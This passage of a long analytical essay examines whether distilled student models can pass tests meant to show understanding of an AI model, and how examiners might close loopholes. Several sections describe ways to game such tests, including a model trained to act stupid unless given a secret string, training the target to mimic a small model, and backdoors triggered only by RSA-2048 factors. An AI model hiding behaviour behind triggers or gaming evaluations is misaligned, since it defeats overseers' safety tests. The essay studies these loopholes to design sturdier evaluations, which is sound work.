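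Wilkenfeld does give credit for what people learn from their calculations. An astronomer can understand a type of supernova partly by remembering the results of computer runs that nobody could repeat by hand. A forecaster who has run the student thousands of times might likewise remember that the target refuses most questions about doses but few about the history of poisons. A person can use that short description, so it counts as some understanding, as would the same description drawn from the target's own answers.

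Shrinking the student further would not necessarily make it readable. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that understanding requires a compact description, at least so far. A player can become unbeatable at noughts and crosses with three rules, but nobody knows a comparably short set for Go. At the time, researchers could not readily compress networks that classify everyday photographs to fewer than about 100,000 parameters. Lillicrap and Kording did not consider these compressed networks understandable to people, nor the much simpler networks that recognise handwritten digits.

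### Evidence that connects the student to the target

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that what people can understand with a neural network is usually limited more by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the real phenomenon, than by the model's opacity. One of Sullivan's examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated residents move house if fewer than 30 per cent of their neighbours are of their own type. The residents end up segregated whether the model runs on a computer or with coins on a checkerboard, so researchers can learn from it without knowing how it was implemented. But to explain why a real city is segregated, they need evidence that real people move for this reason.

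Before the test, the forecaster can compare the refusal student with the target as often as the budget allows, and so gather plenty of evidence that their answers match. Matching answers do not establish Sullivan's link, which has to connect the causes or dependencies that a model reveals with those at work in the real system. Chlenski and colleagues found that models with similar answers often relied on different parts of the text. The forecaster would need evidence that the student and the target respond to the same features of a request.

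Sullivan also concedes that a model offers little understanding if people know only its inputs and outputs, and that opacity can prevent them from understanding how the model works. The second concession matters more here than in Sullivan's main example, a network that predicts diseases from medical records. Doctors can check that network's patterns against what biologists know about the causes of disease. A forecaster who wants to know why a chatbot refuses requests is asking how a model works, and usually has no comparable knowledge to check the answer against.

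Beisbart replies to Sullivan that strong evidence of a network's accuracy does not show that the network contains an explanation. Sullivan also argues, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that people should demand more transparency when a mistake would do more harm. A test used to decide whether a company may release a dangerous model seems to call for a high level of transparency.

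### Learning from complex models

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply to Chirimuuta. They accept that accurate models are often harder to understand, but deny that scientists who use them necessarily understand the brain less well. In their view, Chirimuuta confuses how easily someone can understand a model with how much they can learn about the world from it.

Crook and Kästner compare two people who predict the behaviour of a system that depends on five factors. Bob adds two numbers in his head. He understands his model perfectly, but his predictions are poor. Alice's model covers all five factors, with a different multiplier for each. She forgets one factor and sometimes mixes up the multipliers, but still predicts much better than Bob. They conclude that Alice understands the system better, although she understands her own model less well.

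The example of Alice does not help a forecaster who only runs the refusal student, because Alice works out her predictions herself from a partial grasp of her model. Crook and Kästner say that someone who grasps a phenomenon can make rough predictions without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and intervene in it or at least describe how to. A trained network does not automatically provide these abilities, and researchers have to analyse it and combine their findings with other evidence.

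In one of their cases, researchers trained networks to hold items in memory, some with a mechanism that temporarily changes the strength of connections and some without it. The networks with the mechanism were more robust to losing connections, and their activity was more like that of the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in memory. The comparison gave the researchers evidence about the brain without a full explanation of any of the networks.

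A forecaster could use students in a similar way, for example by training one on whole conversations and another on only the latest message. If both predicted refusals equally well, the target's refusals would probably depend little on what the user had said earlier. The forecaster would have learned something about the target by comparing the two students, even though both were opaque.

The case for using networks as models is stronger in neuroscience, however, because researchers can inspect and alter every part of an artificial network far more easily than they can open and experiment on a brain. A developer already has that access to the target model. The student's only clear advantage is that it is smaller, and the developer would still have to check any findings from it against the target.

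### Simple surrogates

Of these philosophers, only Páez focuses on models of other models. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez argues that very simple surrogates, such as short lists of rules and small decision trees, can give ordinary users a practical understanding of an opaque network. For example, one checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial used only their age and any past failures to appear in court, yet it performed about as well as complex models trained on 64 features. Other researchers extracted a decision tree from an opaque model of diabetes risk and tested whether people could use it to answer questions about the model, including what would happen if a patient's details changed.

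Páez does not extend this claim to student networks in general, and points out that compressing a deep network into a shallower one can produce another black box. To understand a model through a surrogate, users must be able to identify its main features, see how they affect the output and connect them with things they recognise in the world. The surrogate must also be reasonably accurate, and its designers must test whether people understand it.

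Suppose a tree with three questions matches the target's refusals 85 per cent of the time. Someone who has memorised the tree can read a request, predict the result and say which change would probably reverse it. On Páez's account, this person understands the target better than the forecaster with the 95 per cent student does, despite making three times as many errors. (A later section considers whether examiners should require surrogates of this kind.)

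Many different simple surrogates can be equally accurate, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. One decision tree might check whether a request names a dangerous substance, while another checks whether it contains the words "how to". Both could match the target 85 per cent of the time without describing what the target responds to. Páez accepts this on the grounds that a surrogate is a practical tool and need not be literally true. That may be enough for a patient who wants to lower a risk score, but a safety examiner has a more serious problem, because a tree that uses the wrong feature may fail when the requests change.

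### Whether precise prediction requires knowledge of the internals

Alex Turner, whose 2023 proposal asked developers to predict a model's output probabilities, offered a reason to think that high enough accuracy would require understanding. A forecaster could get part of the way by knowing the statistics of web text. Below a certain error, Turner expected, further progress would require at least an implicit model of the relevant circuits, the parts of the network that do particular jobs. Exact probabilities contain information about how a network works, although Turner was unsure how much. (Turner stopped endorsing the proposal in 2024, having come to doubt that models would behave well in training while hiding other goals. The argument about precision does not depend on that question.)

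A stricter test does rule out more explanations, because the forecaster has to match the probability of each answer as well as identify the most likely one. Goldfeder and colleagues recovered small networks' weights from their outputs, which also supports Turner, though they knew each network's design in advance.

Turner accepted the reply that, for any permitted error, a range of algorithms produce outputs within it. A rough count suggests that this range could be wide. Turner had in mind a few hundred prompts. With 200 prompts, a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens and ten bits for each probability, a forecaster's answers contain at most 64 million bits. A target with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each contains about 1.1 trillion bits, roughly 17,000 times as many. This comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because many different sets of weights carry out the same computation. But most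 of the weights could vary without contradicting even perfect answers.

Perfect agreement on every possible input would not settle the matter either. Sullivan gives the example of two programs that compute factorials, such as $7!=7\times6\times5\times4\times3\times2\times1$. One keeps a running product, while the other repeatedly calls itself on the next smaller number and multiplies when the results come back. Both programs give the same output for every input, so even predicting their outputs perfectly could not show which one was running.

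A student may also contain the necessary information without the forecaster learning any of it. Turner's rule against unpredictable helper models was meant to prevent this, so the argument is strongest when people make the predictions themselves.

### What a forecaster can do with an opaque student

In practice, these views differ most over three abilities: answering what-if questions, explaining an error and applying knowledge to a changed network.

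A forecaster can use an opaque student to answer many what-if questions about inputs. If someone asks whether the target would still refuse after the user claimed to be a nurse, the forecaster can add the claim to the request and run the student. Chirimuuta accepts that networks can be used to answer such questions. The forecaster and the student together therefore have one of the abilities that Páez treats as a sign of understanding, as long as the new request is similar enough to the training data. Beisbart would not attribute that ability to the forecaster alone, because the answer comes from the student. A student trained only on the target's outputs cannot be used to directly answer questions about the target's internals, such as what would happen if someone removed one of its layers.

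The student provides at best clues to why the target makes errors. Suppose the target refuses a harmless question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. A student that correctly predicts the refusal reproduces the mistake but does not explain it. The forecaster can delete one word at a time and may find that the student's prediction changes when "kill" is removed. This suggests that the target also reacts to that word, but the forecaster must run the target to check, because the two may depend on different words. Even if the check confirms this, it does not show whether safety training, an added filter or something else causes the refusal, so the developer may not know what to fix.

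The student is least useful when the target changes, because the forecaster then has to distil a new one. Suppose the developer retrains the target to answer more medical questions. The old student does not show which refusals the retraining has affected. Lillicrap and Kording argue that someone who wants to alter a network will find its design, learning rule and training objective far more useful than its weights. A developer who had traced the medical refusals to a particular set of training examples could estimate in advance how removing those examples would change the target's behaviour.

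## Rules on compute, helper models, access and test questions

A distilled student can pass a prediction test when the examiner counts only the compute used to answer questions, lets the forecaster consult any model and asks only about ordinary inputs. The examiner can change all three conditions, but this also affects honest forecasters, who need to run experiments and train their own tools to find out how the target works.

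### Counting fitting compute

The most direct fix is to count all the compute behind the forecaster's predictions toward the cap, including every earlier run of the target. In the worked example, fitting the student took about 10,000 times the cap, so this rule would exclude the student.

The compute formula given earlier covers training the student and running the target. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) adds a term, $2N_SD_{\text{gen}}$, for the $D_{\text{gen}}$ tokens that a student of size $N_S$ generates during on-policy distillation. If the student in the worked example generated a billion tokens, this term would add $10^{18}$ FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the total. Running the target uses nearly all of the compute, so those runs are the most important ones to record.

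Regulators have a similar problem, because some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes a "distillation loophole", in which a developer trains a model on a teacher's outputs and leaves the teacher's training out of the count. In their example, the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 left out the compute used for its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. They propose that developers count all the compute they use upstream of the final system.

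A prediction test does not need to count the target's training, because the target exists whether or not anyone copies it. It needs to count the queries. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) draw the line in about the right place. When a company generates private synthetic data, it counts every run of the generating model, including runs whose output it throws away. If it generates 100 samples and keeps ten, it counts all 100. It does not have to count the training of a parent model used in distillation. (An earlier draft did count teacher models, and Casper and colleagues had supported that.)

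The guidelines also exempt compute that improves a model only through lessons that humans learn, such as exploratory research that leads to a better training method. This exemption would suit a prediction test well. If a forecaster ran the target a million times and formed a theory from the outputs, those runs would not count toward the compute cap, but they would all count if the forecaster trained a student on the outputs. The distinction is weaker when the forecaster is an AI system, because it may learn a lesson by changing its own weights.

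Compute is harder to count for models that already existed. Casper and colleagues would exempt open resources that a developer gets for free, but suggest still counting anything the developer released in the previous six months or so. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model and then use it without counting the compute that went into it. Under this rule, a forecaster could start from a small open model and count only the compute used for distillation. The European Commission also exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, so a student trained on published transcripts of the target's conversations might use very little of the compute allowed under the cap.

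One set of a teacher's answers can train many students, as it did for Lambert and Luccioni. If the examiner divided the computation behind those answers among the students, a forecaster could lower each student's share by training more of them. Counting the full amount against every student prevents this. The same rule covers a student that a developer built earlier for commercial reasons, because the examiner wants to know how much computation produced the answers, whatever its original purpose.

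New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful AI models, shows that the legal treatment of distillation is unsettled. The original version covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment removed the clause on distillation. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Even the original version would not have covered the student in the worked example, which takes about 100 hours on one GPU and so costs far less than $5 million.

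The developer would also have to record the compute it uses, since it has the logs, and an outsider would have to check that record. ARC did not count training compute in its contest because it could not track it. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that describes each activity, shows the calculation and justifies every estimate and exemption. They acknowledge that such reports are a burden and may expose sensitive information. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, provided the company documents its assumptions. An error of that size would not hide a student that exceeds the cap by a factor of 10,000, but it could determine whether a very small student near the cap falls within it.

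Casper and colleagues let developers leave activities out of the compute count if their only purpose is to reduce risks to society. This exemption would be dangerous in a prediction test, because a developer could argue that a student model built for a safety test qualifies.

The main drawback of counting everything is that it also restricts honest forecasters, who run the target to learn about it. Under the 1 per cent cap, running it on 100 prompts of the usual length would use up their whole allowance. Suppose the examiner raised the total allowance to the compute needed to run the target on the full test, but still barred runs on the test questions. A forecaster could then run about 9,700 prompts through the target, train the 500-million-parameter student on the results and still have enough compute to answer the test. That is probably too little data to copy a chatbot in general, but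 it may be enough to copy one narrow behaviour, so an allowance large enough for experiments could also let some students through.

### Turner's rule on helper models

Alex Turner's 2023 proposal, *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, restricts which models a forecaster may consult. A government supplies several hundred varied prompts, and the developers predict the target model's next-token probabilities for each one without running the model. For the prompt "In the year 2042, humans finally", for example, they might predict that the most likely next token is "unlocked", at 4 per cent, followed by "achieved", at 1.5 per cent.

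The examiner compares the logarithms of the predicted and actual probabilities. The developers pass if their average error is below a fixed tolerance. The examiner uses new prompts for each attempt and can give important ones extra weight in the average, such as prompts meant to turn the model into an autonomous agent. Turner also suggested that developers might have to pass at regular points during training before they could continue.

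Developers may use other AI systems to make their predictions, but only systems whose outputs they can predict by the same test. A short calculation shows why this is a serious obstacle for students. For a given token, let $t$ be the target's log-probability, $s$ the student's and $d$ the developer's own prediction of the student. Then

$$|t-d|\le|t-s|+|s-d|$$

If the student behaves much like the target and the developer can predict the student, the developer's predictions must already be close to the target's behaviour. The rule therefore permits an accurate student only when the developer could predict the target almost as well without it.

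This rule has a gap, because the developer may use approved helpers to predict new ones. A developer could predict a very simple model by hand, use it to predict a slightly more complicated one, and continue until the last helper was a good student. If the tolerance were 0.1, each step could add an error of up to 0.1. After ten steps, the developer's predictions by hand could be off by 1.0, or a factor of about 2.7 in probability, even though every helper had passed. Requiring developers to predict every helper unaided would close the gap, but would leave them with hardly any helpers.

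A similar problem arises when developers combine helpers. One commenter pointed out that anyone can predict a ReLU, or a single matrix multiplication if they memorise the weights. A neural network consists largely of such steps, so approved parts could be combined into the student or even the target. Turner had accepted, in an exchange with Hubinger, that people who understand the parts of a system do not necessarily understand the whole, and suggested that developers should also have to predict the combined system's output. An examiner would still have to decide what counts as an AI system, because a spreadsheet that multiplies the student's matrices is ordinary software but does the same job as the student.

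### Making the target easier to predict

A developer that is also the forecaster can change the target model instead of copying it. Commenters on Turner's post suggested several ways to do this. One commenter said a developer could train a model to be very stupid unless the prompt began with a secret string, then predict the stupid version's behaviour for a government that did not know the string. The commenter compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only during official tests.

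Another commenter proposed training the target to give more weight to bigram statistics, which record how often one word follows another. The developer could then look up most of the answers in a table. Turner was concerned about the secret string but thought the bigram method would badly damage the model's performance.

The same commenter suggested training the target to make predictions closer to those of a small model that the developer understands. This reverses distillation, since the large model learns to imitate the small one. The developer would pass the test while understanding only the small model. Another commenter warned that if the training covered only inputs like those in the test, the target could still be unpredictable on other inputs.

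This possibility complicates one benefit Turner claimed for the test, that it would reward developers for building predictable models. That is a real benefit if the models are predictable in general. An examiner could get some evidence of whether they are by testing the target on kinds of prompt that the developer had no reason to expect.

### Turner's doubts and withdrawal

Turner thought the standard might be too strict to use as written. Researchers probably couldn't meet it even for a two-layer language model with 6.3 million parameters, unless they made a serious effort and solved superposition, in which networks store many features in overlapping sets of neurons. One commenter asked whether anybody could meet the standard for an obviously safe variant of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and another thought it would outlaw programs that read handwritten digits. Turner suggested starting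 with a larger permitted error and reducing it over time, but a larger permitted error would also let more opaque helpers qualify.

Turner first claimed that passing the test was enough to justify deploying a model. On 26 June 2023, after the exchange with Hubinger, Turner withdrew that claim and described the test as one tool among several. On 26 March 2024, Turner withdrew endorsement of the whole post, because Turner no longer believed in deceptive alignment (models hiding other goals during training) and so no longer thought that training large language models on text was inherently dangerous. This removes Turner's reason for wanting a ban, but it does not affect whether the helper rule would exclude student models.

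### Trained interpretability tools

The most serious objection to restricting helpers is that much legitimate research on neural networks relies on other neural networks. Interpretability researchers often use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's internal activity into many simpler features. Language models then describe the features. A researcher may understand what these tools are for without being able to predict their outputs, so Turner's rule would exclude the tools.

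In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to describe a target model's internal activity. Their main target was Llama 3.1 8B, and they scored each description by how well another language model could use it to predict when the activity would occur. On activity from ordinary text, a copy of the target scored 49.7 out of 100. Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times larger, scored 33.8 at best, and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. The best explainer was thus a further-trained copy of the target or a close relative, so a ban on copies would remove the most effective version of the tool.

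A better rule might restrict how forecasters use trained models. Li and colleagues say that people must check a model's descriptions of itself with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. An examiner could require the same of any trained tool. Suppose a tool labels one feature "requests about poisons". Before the test, the forecaster can suppress that feature in the target and see whether refusals become less common. If they do, the forecaster can base predictions on that result instead of trusting the tool.

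A student model gives one answer per question, and that answer can be checked only by running the target on the same question, which the test forbids. A rule based on whether a person can check a helper's work would also let forecasters use AI research assistants to write analysis code, since a person can read and test the code. But an assistant that reads each test question and guesses the target's answer acts as a surrogate.

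The simplest way to enforce this rule is to remove all trained models before the questions arrive. That would work for a few hundred prompts, which people could read. With 10,000 prompts, even a forecaster with a correct theory would probably need a language model to decide which prompts count as requests about poisons. The examiner could allow a model for that task alone, but would have to check that it did not also predict the target's answers.

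### Limits on time, information and access

Chan lists several limits that an examiner could place on a forecaster. Some concern knowledge:

- The examiner gives only a high-level description of the test evaluations.
- The examiner describes some of the test evaluations but not others.
- The forecaster sees fewer results from the initial evaluations.

The others limit the forecaster's time, compute and interaction with the target. Chan warns that these limits must not be so strict that nobody could predict even a well-understood model.

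A time limit would probably favour student models. The student in the worked example answers all 10,000 prompts in 25 seconds, whereas a person who spent one minute on each would need about 167 hours. A limit covering the months before the test would make it harder to fit a student, but it would also leave less time for research.

Withholding the exact questions prevents a forecaster from running a student on them, but a forecaster who knows the general topic can write similar prompts, run the student on those and report how often it misbehaves. With 1,000 such prompts and a true rate near 50 per cent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The larger risk is that the examiner's prompts differ from the forecaster's, and a forecaster who uses a theory of the target faces the same risk.

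*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) studies how to predict benchmark scores without seeing the test questions. The predictor receives only a written description of the benchmark and the experimental settings, such as how many options each question has. The purpose is to reduce the cost of pilot studies. The predictor can itself be a trained model, so keeping the questions secret does not force forecasters to work from a theory.

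Limits on access to the target work best against outsiders. A regulator can stop a university team from sending more than 1,000 queries, but a developer has usually run its own model many millions of times before a test begins. A developer also has the weights, which can reduce the data it needs. Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to describe the target's internal activity. With only 0.8 per cent of the available features, the copy reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final scores.

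Chan also asks whether forecasters should submit separate predictions for different amounts of compute. The resulting scores could reveal more than a single score at one cap. With a tenth of the cap, the 500-million-parameter student could answer only about 1,400 of the 10,000 questions. A much smaller student could answer all of them, but probably less accurately. A forecaster with a simple and correct theory would lose little accuracy as the cap fell. The comparison would be unfair to a forecaster whose theory was correct but needed a lot of compute to apply.

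To follow Chan's warning, an examiner could first try the limits on a network that researchers already understand, such as one they built to compute a known decision tree. If people who know the tree can't pass, the limits are too tight. This check doesn't seem to be available for large language models. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger was unsure whether anyone had yet understood a model well enough to catch dangerous failures.

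### Edited activations

Hubinger wanted a standard that did not prescribe a method, partly because the best methods may change. Restricting helper models goes against that aim, but changing the test questions still leaves forecasters free to use any method.

In the comments on his post, Turner suggested asking what the target will do after someone edits its activations. An examiner could switch off some attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) or use activation patching, which copies activity from one run of the model into another. For example, the examiner could run the target on "Paris is the capital of" but replace some of its activity with that from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The forecaster would predict whether the answer changes from France to Italy.

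An ordinary student cannot answer this question, but a forecaster can train a different surrogate to answer it. Li and colleagues trained language models to predict the results of patching Qwen3-8B. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether Qwen's answer would change and what the new answer would be.

| Model predicting the edits | Exactly correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 64.0% |
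| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 5.0% |

Llama had no access to Qwen's weights, but after training it did far better than the untrained model. These surrogates would have exceeded a 1 per cent cap, since they were about as large as the target. They also received the activity that the experimenters copied in, which came from running the target on the second prompt. In a prediction test, the examiner would have to supply that activity. Even so, the results suggest that questions about edits would not stop surrogates for long if forecasters knew about the questions in advance.

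Attribution patching is another shortcut, and it requires no trained surrogate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that testing every component by ordinary patching takes a separate run for each one. Attribution patching estimates the effects from a gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes:

$$\Delta m\approx\left(z^{\text{new}}-z^{\text{old}}\right)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}$$

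Here $m$ is the output of interest, $z^{\text{old}}$ is the component's original activity and $z^{\text{new}}$ is its replacement. A few passes through the network provide the numbers for all components. The approximation may fail for large edits, so researchers confirm the most promising results with real patching. If an examiner asked thousands of questions about edits to one prompt and let the forecaster run the target on that prompt, the forecaster could answer many of them by arithmetic alone.

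Questions about edits also disadvantage some honest forecasters, who might understand a model's behaviour through its training data but know little about individual attention heads.

### Altered weights and new targets

An examiner can also change the target's weights, for instance by removing a layer or training the target on new examples, and ask how the altered model will behave. A student with frozen weights still predicts the original target's behaviour. If the examiner reveals the new training examples, the forecaster can train the student on them too and hope that both models change in the same way. This doesn't work for a removed layer, which has no equivalent in the student.

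The forecaster could also distil the altered target from scratch. If the examiner alters the target only when the questions arrive, the compute used for this distillation counts as answering compute. A forecaster who expects such questions might train a surrogate on many examples of altered models. Li and colleagues mention related work in which researchers trained a small add-on that lets a model describe in words how further training has changed its weights. Such a tool could help an honest forecaster, but its descriptions could also serve as predictions that nobody had checked.

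A more drastic version uses a new target for every question. ARC's contest did this, and learned surrogates performed poorly. The contest's targets took almost no effort to produce because their weights were random. Each trained target would need its own training run, so an examiner could probably use only small ones.

New targets also change what the test measures. Hubinger argues that auditing games, in which investigators try to tell models apart or find differences between them, evaluate the investigators' tools across many models, not their understanding of a particular one. Likewise, a developer that does well on a series of small new networks has shown that its method works on them, but may still know little about the model it plans to release.

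### Worst cases

In the comments under *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger argued that tests of understanding should rest on worst-case guarantees rather than average performance on a narrow set of inputs. A modest way to apply this is to report the forecaster's score in its weakest category, since a good average can hide failures in one category.

In a stricter version of the test, the forecaster must make a general claim, for example that the target will never give instructions for making a nerve agent in reply to a prompt of under 1,000 tokens. A separate team then looks for a counterexample. The forecaster can use a student to search for counterexamples beforehand, but the search may find none because the student failed to copy the relevant behaviour.

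A forecaster could improve the student by finding prompts on which it disagrees with the target and adding them to the training data. This takes more queries and helps only with failures the search can find. Like random queries, it would miss a well-hidden backdoor. The examiner's team has the same problem. Hubinger gives the example of "RSA-2048-style problems". RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. If a model misbehaved only when shown the number's factors, an examiner who did not know them could not write a question that triggered the misbehaviour.

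Honest forecasters would also find such claims hard to make. A forecaster who understands a target well enough to predict nearly all of its behaviour may still be unable to rule out a rare exception, and would then have to choose between a weak claim and one that might be false.

### Behaviour after removing training data

Hubinger also proposed a test based on training data. When testers find a fault in a model, the developer must fix it only by removing training data and retraining. A developer who can do this has shown some understanding of what the model learns from each example. A commenter objected that nobody could afford to retrain a model near the frontier for such a test. Hubinger agreed that the test was too expensive to carry out literally, but expected researchers could find a good approximation if they needed one.

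The test is to predict how the target would behave if its developer had left out certain data. An ordinary student gives no information about this because it learns from the finished target, but researchers have built several kinds of surrogate specifically for this purpose.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the example is in the training data and 0 if it is not. They then calculate how a small change in each weight would affect some output $f$ of the trained model, and predict the effect of removing data with

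$$\hat f(w)=f(\mathbf 1)+\sum_i(w_i-1)\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

The calculation follows the effect of each example through the whole of training. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing a random 1 per cent of the data and predicting the model's loss. For a small image classifier, their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the true values, while earlier methods reached only 0.25. For further training of the language model Gemma 2B, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

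This accuracy depends on Ilyas and Engstrom keeping every random choice in training the same, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, and on a training process in which small changes in the data have smooth effects. Hubinger's test also requires removing data that a developer has chosen to fix a fault, rather than a random 1 per cent. A forecaster can use the method to find out which examples matter most, but not what the model learned from them.

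Formulas that add up a separate effect for each example can fail when one example's effect depends on which others are present. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) illustrates this with groups of training data in pairs. Suppose there are two pairs, and the model learns a skill only if its training includes at least one group from each. A standard method for dividing credit gives each of the four groups a score of one quarter. Any two groups then add up to one half, although two groups from different pairs produce the skill and two from the same pair do not. An examiner could write questions about such combinations, but more flexible surrogates that predict the result for a whole combination can capture these effects too.

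Forecasters can also retrain smaller models with and without the data. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different collections of text. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model generally rose and fell with those of a 760-million-parameter model, although the smaller model took 175 times less compute to train. On some tests this held even when the small model's answers were no better than random guesses. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, were less reliable on two sets of factual and reading questions. If the examiner set the cap at 1 per cent of the compute needed to retrain the target, both small models would fit under it.

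Counting the compute used for fitting towards the cap would exclude some of these methods. In one experiment, *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) retrained a small model on 1,000 different subsets of its data to fit a linear surrogate. A forecaster who did this with a large target would have to train it a thousand times before answering any questions. The examiner would also need to retrain the target to check even one prediction. Using only the data from a late, short stage of training would reduce the compute needed for retraining.

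### Keeping the type of question secret

Forecasters trained or calculated surrogates for edits and data removal because they knew what kind of question to expect. An examiner could withhold the kind of question until the forecaster had handed over all its models and files. The test might then mix questions about edited activations, altered weights and removed data. A surrogate prepared for only one of these would do badly on the rest, and building another would count as answering compute.

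The mixture of questions would be hard to keep secret once several developers had taken the test. It could also make honest forecasters do badly if their understanding of the target did not suit the questions. Chan's warning applies here too, so the examiner would need to check that people who understand a simple network can answer the same mixture of questions about it.

The table compares the rules.

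| Rule | Surrogates it stops | What can get past it | Cost to an honest forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count fitting compute | Most students that need new runs of the target | Very small students; students built from exempt models or public data | Experiments on the target use up the allowance |
| Allow only predictable helpers | Opaque students | Chains of helpers; a target that the developer has made easier to predict | Excludes most trained interpretability tools and AI assistants |
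| Limit time, information and access | Students that need the exact questions or many new queries | Students a developer built earlier; predictors that work from descriptions | Less time and evidence for research |
| Ask about edited activations | Students that copy only outputs | Models trained on the results of edits; attribution patching | Favours knowledge of internal parts over other kinds of understanding |
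| Alter the target's weights | Students with frozen weights | Students given the same further training | Requires knowledge of how changes to weights affect behaviour |
| Use a new target for each question | Students of a single target | Surrogates trained on many networks | Rewards a general method, not knowledge of the model awaiting release |
| Ask about worst cases | Students with good averages but a weak category | Students with failures that nobody can trigger | Requires general claims that are hard to support |
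| Ask about removed training data | Students of the finished target | Calculations like those of Ilyas and Engstrom; small retrained models | Requires access to the training data |

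## Requiring an explanation that someone else can use

An examiner can also leave the forecaster's methods unrestricted but require an explanation of the target instead of predictions. A separate reader, either a person or an AI system, uses the explanation to predict the target's behaviour within a time limit, and the examiner scores those predictions. The forecaster may consult any number of opaque students while writing, but the reader does not receive them, so the students can raise the score only by improving the explanation.

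### Simulatability

Researchers first used tests of this kind to compare methods of explaining models. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defined the property behind these tests, simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton accepted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought that human limits would keep disagreement within several orders of magnitude. The 500-million-parameter student in the worked example is well outside that range. It needs about a billion operations per token, so a person doing one every ten seconds would take more than 300 years to process one token.

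On this definition, no type of model is inherently transparent. Lipton points out that a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and that a model's size can grow much faster than the work each prediction takes. A balanced tree with 20 levels of questions has about a million endpoints but needs only 20 checks to reach any of them. Someone could use such a tree quickly without understanding what it does overall, and a lookup table takes only one step. An examiner therefore has to limit the length of the explanation as well as the reader's time.

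Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim turned the idea into experiments in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In their "forward simulation", a person receives an explanation and an input and must say what the model will output, even if that output is wrong. In "counterfactual simulation", the person also sees the output and must say what change to the input would alter it. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) used similar tasks about recommendations for imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on outside knowledge. Recent work on language models mostly uses "counterfactual" for a slightly different task, in which the reader sees the target's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a related one.

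### Explanations that leak the answer

Forward simulation has a serious flaw, which researchers call leakage, if every test question comes with its own explanation. Suppose the refusal student predicts that the target will refuse a request, and the forecaster writes, "The target will decline this because it is unsafe." The reader predicts a refusal and is right as often as the student, without learning anything about the target.

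In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a trained language model as the reader and found that explanations commonly leak the answer. They estimated that human-written explanations gave it away about 85 per cent of the time on common-sense questions and about 97 per cent of the time on judging how one sentence relates to another. They wanted to know whether an explanation contains anything else useful, though they do not regard leakage as a fault in itself.

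Their reader predicts the target's output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. For question $i$, let $a_i$ equal 1 if the reader is right with both and 0 if not, and let $b_i$ do the same for the input alone. An explanation counts as leaking ($k_i=1$) if the reader is right from the explanation alone, and otherwise $k_i=0$. With $n_k$ questions in each group, the leakage-adjusted score is

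$$\text{LAS}=\frac12\left(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1\right),\qquad \text{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}(a_i-b_i)$$

Suppose a forecaster explains 1,000 of the target's decisions about requests, with these results:

| Explanations | Number | Reader right without them | Reader right with them | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | 60% | 99% | 39 |
| Not leaking | 100 | 60% | 59% | −1 |
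| All | 1,000 | 60% | 95% | 35 |

The plain gain is 35 points, but the adjusted score is $(39-1)/2=19$ because it weights the leaking and non-leaking groups equally, however many explanations leak. The non-leaking explanations in this example are useless, so the forecaster still gets 19 points for giving away answers.

The adjustment changed the experimental results substantially. On the sentence task, one model's explanations let the reader predict 99.97 per cent of its outputs, but the adjusted score was only 4.3 points. Another model's explanations let the reader predict 93.7 per cent of its outputs, but the adjusted score was −15.8 because the explanations that did not leak the output tended to mislead the reader.

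Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, criticised this measure because it can still be high when all but one of the explanations simply encode the answer, and is undefined when all of them do. Their alternative withholds explanations during the test. In their analogy, a student who wants to predict a university's admissions decisions studies past applications, the decisions and the committee's reasons, and then predicts decisions on new applications without seeing any reasons. A reason such as "we received far too many applications" would not help the student make those predictions.

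In their automated version, the reader is itself a distilled student. One copy trains on the target's outputs, and another trains on the same outputs with explanations added. The score is

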